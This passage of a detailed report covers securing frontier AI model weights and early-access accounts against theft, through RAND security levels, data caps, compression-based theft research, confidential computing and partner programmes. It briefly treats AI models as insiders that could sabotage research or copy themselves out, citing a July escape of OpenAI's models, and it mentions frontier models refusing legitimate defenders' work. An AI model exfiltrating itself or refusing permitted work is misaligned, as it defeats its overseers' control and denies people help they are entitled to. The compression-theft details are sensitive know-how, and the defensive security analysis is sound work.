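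Copies of a model multiply easily because training produces checkpoints, researchers want their own versions and each data centre that runs the model needs the file. At SL2, RAND expects a laboratory to keep weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and to track copies across its network. At SL3, the weights move to dedicated machines under central control. Most other protections depend on keeping track of copies, because a laboratory can't monitor or encrypt a copy it has forgotten. In one accident RAND cites, Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of confidential data in 2023, about the size of 36 copies of the 1.05 TB model in the earlier example.

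Anyone with access to the weights could steal them or have their login stolen by a thief. Suppose each authorised person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. If the laboratory requires two people to approve any copying, an insider theft needs at least two willing people.

| People with access (illustrative) | Chance of at least one willing thief | Chance of at least two |
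|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

On these invented numbers, a laboratory with 100 authorised people and a two-person rule is safer than one with 20 people and no such rule. The last column probably overstates the risk of a conspiracy, because two willing thieves would still have to find each other. But it leaves out the risk that a colleague approves a request without reading it, which may be the more common failure.

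The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease the conflict, because people who can use a model but not copy it are much less dangerous.

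### Stopping people who already have permission

Researchers constantly need to run a model but seldom need to read the whole file of weights. A hardened interface lets them run the model without giving them access to the file. It accepts a short list of commands, such as running a test and returning the score, and has no command for copying. RAND recommends keeping the interface's code as small as possible, because every extra function could contain a flaw. An intruder who steals a researcher's login gets only the researcher's limited access, so the interface protects against both insiders and outsiders. It is less well suited to research on a model's internals, which requires seeing many of the model's numbers, and a laboratory has to decide how much of that access to allow.

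Two-person approval works best when the computer enforces it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a non-profit group of security specialists, suggests splitting secret keys so that neither person can act alone. At least one of the two must belong to the most heavily vetted staff group.

An insider-threat programme aims to detect a thief before or during the theft. It combines computer logs with information from personnel, legal and building-security staff, because one department may see only a harmless-looking part of the pattern. The badge and travel records of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, might each have looked normal alone, but comparing them might have raised suspicion sooner.

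Loyal employees can also help a thief without knowing it. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs, such as a belief that the company should be more open. RAND therefore adds occasional tests of employees' integrity to the stronger monitoring in its SL4 benchmark. Criminals can use bribery and threats too, so these measures are also useful to laboratories that aren't worried about spies.

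### Limits on outgoing data

A model's size helps its defenders, because a laboratory can limit how much data can pass between the machines that hold the weights and everything else. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, an attacker can't take more than that over the network. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.

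The time a full copy would take is the size of the file divided by the daily allowance. With an assumed allowance of 10 GB a day, the 1.05 TB model would take

1,050 GB / 10 GB per day = 105 days.

That is 15 weeks, longer than the 13 weeks before release in the earlier example, so the thief would still be copying when the model went on sale. The defenders would also have 105 days to notice. If they had a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the thief would finish undetected 35 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 105).

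Compression weakens this defence. If the thief can shrink the file to a tenth of its size, copying takes about 10 days and the chance of finishing undetected rises to 90 per cent. The laboratory can restore the original 105 days by cutting the allowance to 1 GB a day, if its legitimate users can manage with that.

A cap on outbound data is far more useful before a model is released, mainly because the model has fewer users. Suppose an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A released model with 100 million users would send out 3 TB a day, almost three times the size of its weights, so a useful cap would be very difficult to set. An unreleased model with 3,000 users would need to send out only 90 MB a day, and at that rate sending out the full weights would take about 32 years. AI agents that write code all day would need a higher cap, because they produce much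 more text than people read.

RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some called it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, they may have been thinking of different models.

Laboratories can tighten a cap on outgoing data without cutting users off. Ordinary text compresses better than weights do, so compressing answers allows a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing a message out only if it matches an incoming request, alongside checks on traffic and users' identities. It also reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data.

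### What the compression study found

The tenfold compression above may be a cautious estimate. Companies normally compress models so that they run quickly and cheaply, which limits how small they can make them. A thief doesn't need to run the compressed model, so can compress it further and repair it afterwards with extra training, even if that is slow and expensive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would allow compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss, and would reduce the time for a theft from months to days.

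Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the 7 trillion used to build it. The repaired model lost 1.6 per cent in accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same training, so the ability had survived compression. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, scored 48.5 on the same test, compared with 34 for the best existing compression method.

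The results also hint that larger models compress better. The numbers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed close to the originals at only 0.1 bits per parameter. Applied to the 1.05-trillion-parameter model, the figures would look like this:

| Bits per parameter | Size of the file | Days at 10 GB a day | Days at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, as in the earlier example | 1,050 GB | 105 | 1,050 |
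| 1.15, tested on a small model | 151 GB | 15 | 151 |
| 0.1, extrapolated | 13 GB | 1.3 | 13 |

The last row is much less certain than the others. For the Llama model, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, rather than testing what the repaired model can do. Even the second row assumes that a method tested on a small model works on one 700 times as large. A knowledge test may also miss damage that would show up in long tasks, where Mythos Preview had its advantage over other models. The repair also needs people who can train a very large model, so compression probably helps a state or a rival developer more than a ransomware gang.

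The study assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server and works only over the network, so it does not cover an insider who can connect a storage device. It considers three defences for the model itself: making the weights harder to compress, continually changing the system so that the weights are harder for an intruder to find, and hiding a forensic watermark in the weights that lets the owner show where a leaked copy came from.

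Brown and colleagues found all three promising but favoured the watermark, which was effective, cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, however, so its value depends on who the thief is. A rival that planned to sell a stolen model would risk the owner proving the theft. The watermark could also help an owner find out which copy leaked, as Mistral did when a customer's employee released its model. But if a gang runs the model privately, the owner can't check it for a watermark.

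### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. An intruder with full control of the server might then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip has a sealed area that other software on the machine can't read. Before the laboratory sends the decryption key, the chip proves with a cryptographic signature that it is genuine and is running approved software. It then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and encrypts anything that leaves.

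This mostly helps against intruders who have taken over a server and against a cloud host's administrators, who control the machines but don't need to see the weights. It helps less against an insider who can get harmful code approved, because the chip will run approved code.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found important gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depended partly on a secure area in the server's main processor, which the draft's preferred design would leave out. Manufacturers also did not design their products to resist physical attacks, so a technician with the right equipment and enough time alone with a server is still a threat. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a laboratory that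 wants them by 2029 has to ask its suppliers now.

### Isolated networks and the SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. An unreleased model is easier to protect because no customers need to reach it. The laboratory can keep it on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, until it wants to share the model with partners.

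Thiergart and colleagues turned this idea into a detailed draft. Their organisation, the SL5 Task Force, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security engineers from frontier laboratories took part, and the acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not imply their endorsement. The first version focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

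The draft puts "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models, inside a larger protected network. The outer network has no external connections but can join several sites through encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a hidden flaw. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave, on a confined machine.

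A hardware cap on how much data can leave an enclave should hold even if every other defence fails. According to the draft, this works only while the model is much larger than the output people need from it. To save capacity, a laboratory could remove the model's working notes from its answers before they leave. Anything too big for the cap must travel on encrypted disks, so training one model across several sites might become impractical or impossible.

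The rooms follow American rules for handling secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices and normally no windows. Two people from the most trusted group must always be present, and everyone else, including staff one level below that group, needs an escort.

Unlike RAND's study, the draft treats AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. The July escape of OpenAI's models makes this threat easy to take seriously. Many of the defences against states would also hinder a model, but the draft contains none designed specifically to stop one.

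The plan also leaves large questions open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Training data from outside could contain hidden attacks, and there is no reliable way to find them yet. Nobody knows whether even doubly encrypted links between distant sites would withstand a capable state. No laboratory is known to have carried out the plan, so the document gives no evidence of how well the parts would work together.

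A laboratory doesn't need most of SL5 to keep out criminals. Shielded walls add nothing against a gang that can't get past SL3. But isolation removes the gang's usual ways in, such as stolen passwords and malicious software updates from the internet, and a laboratory could isolate a few sensitive models without attempting the rest of SL5.

### Models on the shelf

A shelved model is easier to protect than one in use, because no one has to run it. The laboratory can encrypt the weights, move them to offline storage and split the key among several people. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it without the key.

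The key then needs as much protection as the weights did. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so no cap on outgoing data would stop or slow its theft. RAND's SL1 to SL4 benchmarks allow a laboratory to keep some way of recovering a lost key. SL5 does not, because an attacker could use the same method to steal the key, so a laboratory at that level risks permanently losing access to its own weights if it loses the key.

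Deleting a model removes the risk of theft if the laboratory deletes every copy, including checkpoints, backups and files at cloud hosts. If it can't find them all, destroying the encryption key makes any encrypted copies useless. Some laboratories have reasons to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for as long as the company exists. Offline encryption is better for models a laboratory wants to keep. Deletion deserves more consideration than it seems to get for a model that was never used much and was abandoned because it was too dangerous.

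### Why algorithmic insights are harder to guard

None of these measures gives much protection to algorithmic insights. An insight that fits in 1,000 characters would use about a millionth of a 1 GB daily allowance, and an engineer can memorise it and walk out of an air-gapped building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways in which insights could leak. The people they consulted thought that human approaches, and weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures, were highly feasible routes for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. Even an amateur can pick up an insight from a conference talk, for example, whereas many of the most worrying methods of stealing weights are open only to states.

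Their study defines five security levels for insights, numbered like those for weights. Before adding the measures for insights, a laboratory has to meet a suitable level for its weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal how their makers improved them. The two levels can differ, and a laboratory might reasonably pair level 4 for weights with level 2 for insights.

The main measure from the second level up is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know the whole of a valuable method. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, an insider-threat programme and divisions within the network. At the fourth and fifth, a laboratory might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, and may need government help.

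OpenAI already does some of this. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* relays a 2025 Financial Times report about "information tenting", under which only approved staff could discuss the o1 model in shared offices during its development. The company also kept important technology on offline computers and blocked unapproved internet connections. Such rules would make it harder for an insider like Ding to collect a thousand files about other people's work, but they wouldn't stop researchers from taking what they know to a rival.

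### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

In May 2024 RAND said that none of its priority measures was widely in place, but that laboratories could introduce all of them within a year. The measures included storing weights centrally, authorising fewer people to access them, hardening interfaces and running insider-threat programmes, most of which belong to SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below that level.

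Daily Sabah attributes the unverified rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes a named critic, Brianna Rosen, who says the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen is a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices and is now research director at the think tank IAPS. Her statement makes the rating more credible, although she may have relied on some of the same information as the unnamed sources.

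The published summaries don't identify who assessed the companies or which measures were missing, so "just below SL3" could mean a late software audit or an insider-threat programme that hardly exists. The rating concerns how well the companies could resist an attack. Newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* report notes that it is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in the summaries. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* adds that Anthropic accepted the need to invest more against advanced state attackers. OpenAI said that security was a priority and that it had many layers of protection, some of which used AI, but this description could fit a company at SL2, SL3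 or SL4.

According to Gupta, Anthropic had already said in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not think any leading developer had reached the level required. Companies rarely volunteer that their security is inadequate, so the admission is strong evidence about Anthropic. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, since it can't inspect their defences.

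### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out

The August admission closely matches the limits of Anthropic's own ASL-3 Security Standard, which the company first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect weights from hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and most employees. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

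Shortly before the release, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 must stop. These are people who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it for a limited time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them. Employees who already work with the weights are the insiders with the best chance of stealing them. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a laboratory could satisfy ASL-3 and still fall below SL3.

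Later in 2025 a dispute began over whether the staff of cloud hosts count as insiders. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that if a host's executives ordered staff to take the weights, those staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He considered this corporate espionage, which the standard covers, so he thought Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. If the host's staff count as sophisticated insiders, the standard excludes them and Anthropic has not broken its policy.

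Jason Clinton, a senior Anthropic security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did elsewhere. This answers the charge that Anthropic made an exception for its cloud hosts, but he did not say which category the hosts' staff belong to.

Habryka's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words when a rival company organises the theft, since its staff would be acting for an outside competitor. A single dishonest technician looks more like an insider and is probably the more realistic threat. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic and would risk their whole cloud business if customers learned that they stole from a customer. Confidential computing would limit what either the company or the technician could do, but today's chips don't reliably protect against someone who can open the server.

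### What SL3 means for criminals, insiders and states

Gupta's summary suggests that the companies' current defences can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. This is probably right for hobbyists and opportunists, since even SL2 should stop most of them from reaching the weights. It slightly overstates the protection against organised gangs, because RAND says only that a system at SL3 can "likely" stop a crime syndicate, and the companies may be below that level.

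Even defences that would probably stop any single attempt leave a real risk if there are many attempts. Suppose that SL3 defeats 95 per cent of serious operations by criminal syndicates. If ten syndicates tried independently in one year, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 per cent. So far the number of serious attempts seems to be small. By Anthropic's account, the criminal group GTG-50020 tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group was seeking access to the model, and stealing the weights would have been harder.

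A rating of "just below SL3" is less reassuring about insiders than about any other non-state attackers. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, so almost everything that protects a laboratory from its own staff is part of SL3, which the companies may not have completed. A gang could also exploit this by paying an employee to do what its hackers can't.

SL3 was never meant to be sufficient against states. A few of RAND's experts thought it would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Anthropic's admission about state hackers and Rosen's assessment both suggest a level of vulnerability somewhere between these views.

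Some state hackers, such as those of APT41, also steal for personal gain. If a group like that tried to steal a model to sell it, a laboratory at SL3 would have to defend against some of a state's skills, even though the motive was criminal.

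## What protects access that is given before release?

A developer can keep an unreleased model's weights on an isolated network, but it still exposes the model if it lets outsiders use it, because a thief could get hold of any account it gives them. The developer therefore has to know who is behind each request and limit what a thief could do with one stolen account.

Developers accept the risk of early access for several reasons. Anthropic let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview first because it feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely in 2026 (Nolan, 2026). By June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Safety evaluators check a developer's own tests and look for dangers that its staff have missed. Government institutes do similar work, and CEPA, an American think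 tank, notes that they can also draw on national security information.

Contractors who supply training data or test models also get some access. They are easy to forget when a company lists its trusted partners, but one contractor's permission was enough to let outsiders into Mythos Preview. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes another lapse, in which an Anthropic contractor left a folder open online containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Nobody is known to have misused it.

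### Who gets into Project Glasswing

Access to Project Glasswing was by invitation from Anthropic, and WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, found no way to apply. Most of the launch partners were large companies whose software or networks many others depend on, such as Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase. The partners also included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI models, so Anthropic was letting commercial rivals use its best unreleased model. Identity checks don't protect against a rival that has been invited, so Anthropic has to rely on contracts, monitoring and the partners' wish to stay in the programme.

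Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists four ways to reach the model: Anthropic's own API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each needs its own check on who may use the model, and a mistake in any of these checks could let in an unauthorised user. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A thief who collected a billion output tokens would therefore run up a charge of $125,000, which somebody would normally question. But Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, and a partner using credits has less reason to check its bill.

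In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list them. It is sensible to choose partners by the harm an attack on them could cause, but this does not show how well they can protect their passwords. A water company, for example, may badly need the model but have a much smaller security team than Apple.

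Security teams can now apply for access to a newer model, Mythos 5.2, through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Like Mythos 5, the model also has a Fable version with safeguards that allow a broader release, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A stolen Mythos login is therefore valuable mainly for tasks that Fable would refuse.

### How OpenAI divides its users

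OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs the programme as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. Frontier models were refusing legitimate work from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August the company introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

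OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as ways around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95 per cent. This is OpenAI's own test, and it leaves out the less aggressive work that Blue is meant for, such as analysing malware. But it suggests that someone planning a break-in would gain little from stealing a Blue account and a great deal from stealing a Red one.

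Individuals can apply for OpenAI's Blue tier, but Red is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber, a later model, requires separate approval, a verified security set-up and requests sent from approved network addresses. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects. This hardly slows a thief who steals an account with reduced refusals, but most of a company's accounts won't have them. Members may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers.

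### What each control prevents

| Control | The failure it addresses | Who or what can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A criminal applies under a false name | A dishonest employee of a genuine partner |
| Credentials bound to a person and a device | A thief tricks a user out of a password, or buys one | Malware on the user's own computer |
| A separate environment for each partner | An intruder at one partner reaches another's work | An attack on a supplier that several partners share |
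| Short-lived permissions | An old account or a stolen login token still works | A thief who acts before the permission expires |
| Logging and anomaly detection | Somebody misuses a valid login | A thief who imitates the real user's work |
| Usage caps | A thief resells access or collects answers in bulk | A thief who needs only a few good answers |
| Audits of suppliers | A contractor with weak security holds keys or plans | A weakness that appears after the audit |
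| Rapid revocation | The owner discovers a theft but can't stop it | Answers that the thief has already saved |

The table leaves out hiding a model's address because outsiders can guess it, as the group that reached Mythos Preview did. The server has to stop them by checking each account's permissions. OpenAI publishes the exact names of its cyber models in its help pages, which also say that selecting a model doesn't grant access to it. Publishing the names does no harm as long as the permission check works, and if it fails, a secret name would only delay an intruder.

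#### Proving who is there

According to Biometric Update, an identity check connects an account to a real person when they apply. A hardware key then protects later sign-ins, because the secret that proves the user's identity stays on a small physical device. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, has published the argument that credentials nobody can phish or copy make stolen accounts much harder and more expensive to resell.

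OpenAI requires individual members to have such a key and won't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager. Members who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection. This restriction guards against a common way of breaking into a company, which is to persuade its help desk to reset somebody's password.

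When OpenAI announced stricter sign-in rules for individuals, it gave organisations the easier option of attesting that their own sign-on systems resisted phishing. An attestation is only the customer's word, so the verified set-up that GPT-6 Cyber requires is a clear improvement.

Hardware keys protect people's sign-ins, but automated software usually connects with an API key, which is a string of characters that anyone can copy. If the key works only from approved network addresses, a criminal who copies it to a computer elsewhere can't use it, although an intruder inside the partner's network still could.

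Thieves can also steal the token a server issues after a successful sign-in. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 case in which thieves took tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data from the business software Salesforce, then searched the data for more passwords and keys. Short-lived tokens reduce this danger, but the Drift thieves also had refresh tokens, which can be used to get new ones. A developer therefore needs to limit both kinds.

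People's permissions should expire too, because an evaluator's account may otherwise still work months after their contract ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, regular searches for dormant accounts and a checklist for ending each engagement.

#### Noticing misuse and stopping it

The developer of an unreleased model has only a few users to watch, so it can find out what each of them is supposed to be doing. For example, a bank's security account that suddenly started building websites ought to attract attention. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some approved security customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data, until it can offer automated monitoring of records stored in the customers' own systems.

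Those customers have good reason to be careful, because logs of security work may describe unfixed flaws. The partners' reports of 10,000 serious flaws therefore needed protection, as did their logins.

Usage caps limit the damage while the developer reacts. OpenAI tells customers that changes to a project's Daybreak access can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, though it may have a faster way to block an account in an emergency. In the case CrowdStrike reported in May, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that rate, an intruder could send nearly 1.5 million in 15 minutes. A cap of 1,000 requests a day would limit the thief to 1,000 answers from that account.

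A developer also needs to be able to cut off some users without cutting off everyone. In June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to limit two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US nationals. Anthropic couldn't do this, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to a paper by Social Cyber. A developer that couldn't separate its users after a theft might have to do the same. When OpenAI found a fault in its identity checks, it removed only the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

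#### Partners and their suppliers

Separate environments limit how far an intruder can get from one stolen account. OpenAI requires members to use a dedicated API project for Daybreak and to keep it separate from anything that serves their own customers. Otherwise, a flaw in a member's public chatbot might let strangers use a restricted model.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators pass a security assessment before getting access. The same rule would make sense for data contractors such as Mercor. An assessment can quickly go out of date, though, and Mercor might have passed one a week before the poisoned software library reached it.

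### What RUSI found about deeper access

The study by Hurel and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to match these controls to different kinds of access. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, after three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier laboratories. Google supported the project. The study covers closed models and independent evaluators, but not regulators or police.

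The study uses three levels of access. An evaluator with black-box access can send queries and read the answers, but can't see how the model works. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's probabilities for possible next words, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and detailed documents about how the developer built the model.

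An attacker can start with less access than they want. Hurel and colleagues trace pathways that begin with an accident, a stolen credential or an account that should have expired. The attacker then gains further privileges, which may lead to tampering with the model or copying it. An account that can only send queries is therefore worth protecting both for the answers it provides and because an attacker may use it to gain further access.

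Their access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means that it helps considerably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are three of the matrix's eight rows, turned on their side:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
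|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model, including by distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to rebuild it | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with it | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
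| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not applicable | High |

The ratings do not measure how bad a loss would be. Stolen credentials get the same rating in all three columns, but a login that can only send queries is worth much less to a thief than one that gives access to the weights. The ratings are based on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents because there is little data on attacks through evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect to revise them.

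The comparison still helps decide how to treat evaluators with different jobs. One evaluator might test whether a model will help write malware, which requires only queries. A hardware key, a usage cap and an account that expires when the test ends would cover most of the risk. However, this evaluator would also write a report on how to get past the model's safeguards. The matrix rates accidental exposure of evaluation results as high, so the evaluator's laptops and email need protection too.

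An evaluator checking whether a model is hiding its real aims may need to examine its internal activity while it works, because its answers may not settle the question. Sending the evaluator the weights would create another copy to guard. The study recommends giving such evaluators access inside secure environments from which they can't export data, with logged sessions and screened staff.

Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on what each level of access means, and on common standards for granting, monitoring and withdrawing it. They also propose that companies share information about incidents. This could improve the matrix most, because a few years of real cases would show which ratings are wrong.

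### A thousand accounts

Suppose a developer shares an unreleased model with 40 partner organisations, each with 25 authorised users, so that there are 1,000 accounts. If each account independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise in a month, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63 per cent.

With half as many accounts, the chance falls to 39 per cent. The developer could instead keep the same number of accounts and make each one harder to steal. In the table, better controls cut the monthly risk to 0.01 per cent, an illustrative figure.

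| Accounts | Monthly risk per account | At least one theft in a month | At least one in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 4.9% | 14% |

On these numbers, protecting every account ten times better reduces the risk far more than closing half of them. But closing unused accounts has almost no downside, and may reduce the risk by more than the table shows if their owners wouldn't notice a theft.

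In practice, account thefts aren't independent. All 25 users at one partner may depend on the same sign-on system, so one break-in could expose all their accounts. If each partner had a 0.1 per cent monthly chance of losing all its accounts together, and accounts could be stolen in no other way, the chance of any theft in a month would be only 3.9 per cent. The average number of stolen accounts would still be one a month, because each theft would take 25.

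The risk then depends on how the developer halves the number of accounts. Removing half the users at every partner would leave 40 sign-on systems to attack and the same 3.9 per cent chance of a theft. Dropping 20 partners would cut that chance to 2 per cent. Neither approach would help much if an attacker put malicious code in software that all the partners used, or if the developer's own server stopped checking permissions.

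### Wider access or narrower?

By June 2026, Project Glasswing had about 200 partners. If each had 25 users, and each account had the original 0.1 per cent risk of being stolen in a month, the chance of at least one theft that month would be over 99 per cent. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, a developer has to assume that thieves always have some of the accounts.

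Developers still argue for wider access, because defenders who have to wait may be attacked with similar models before they have fixed their systems. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic also said that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. If so, helping more people find flaws could just add to the backlog, unless they also used the model to write patches, as many partners did.

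Independent evaluators want deeper access more than additional accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public shouldn't have to rely on AI companies "grading their own homework", and that most outside assessments use only public information and products. They want auditors to examine internal models, training processes and information security. Auditors might then find a weakness that a thief would otherwise have used, so this access could reduce the risk of theft as well as add to it.

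The case for open models is that restricted access leaves people out. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can study the model, small organisations don't need an invitation, and nobody can withdraw it. The last point has some force, because Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight in June. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, have recommended that the UK run frontier AI locally to protect itself from a "foreign kill switch". That would mean keeping copies outside the developer's control, but not publishing the weights. Publishing them would give attackers the model without any need to steal it. It would also end the defenders' head start, so the argument for publishing is much stronger once defenders have had time to patch.

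Different groups need different kinds of access before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. The first two can often work with a small team, which a developer can give deep access in a closed environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise it for the other auditors.

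Many more people need access for defensive work, but most of them don't need the model's internals. Hardware keys, usage caps and expiring permissions let a developer admit more of them with less added risk. The developer can also provide the model's output without giving people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans business customers' code and suggests patches. Someone who stole a customer's account could submit code for scanning, but could presumably use the model less freely than in an open-ended chat.

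These measures help least with defenders who test a company's security by attacking it. These testers need much the same answers as a criminal does, and a scanning service or a heavily filtered model won't provide those answers. A thief who used a stolen Daybreak Red account for one afternoon might get a working exploit before anyone cut off access, so a developer still has good reason to keep the number of such accounts small.

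## What does the law require, and what does stronger security cost?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that bear on the theft of unreleased models. The three American laws mostly require a developer to describe how it protects its weights and to follow that description. The European law requires adequate protection, and a voluntary code supplies most of the detail. None of them requires a RAND security level, although Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* calls SL3 the "required" standard.

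### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main security duty applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, so the law still covers models that a developer has shelved.

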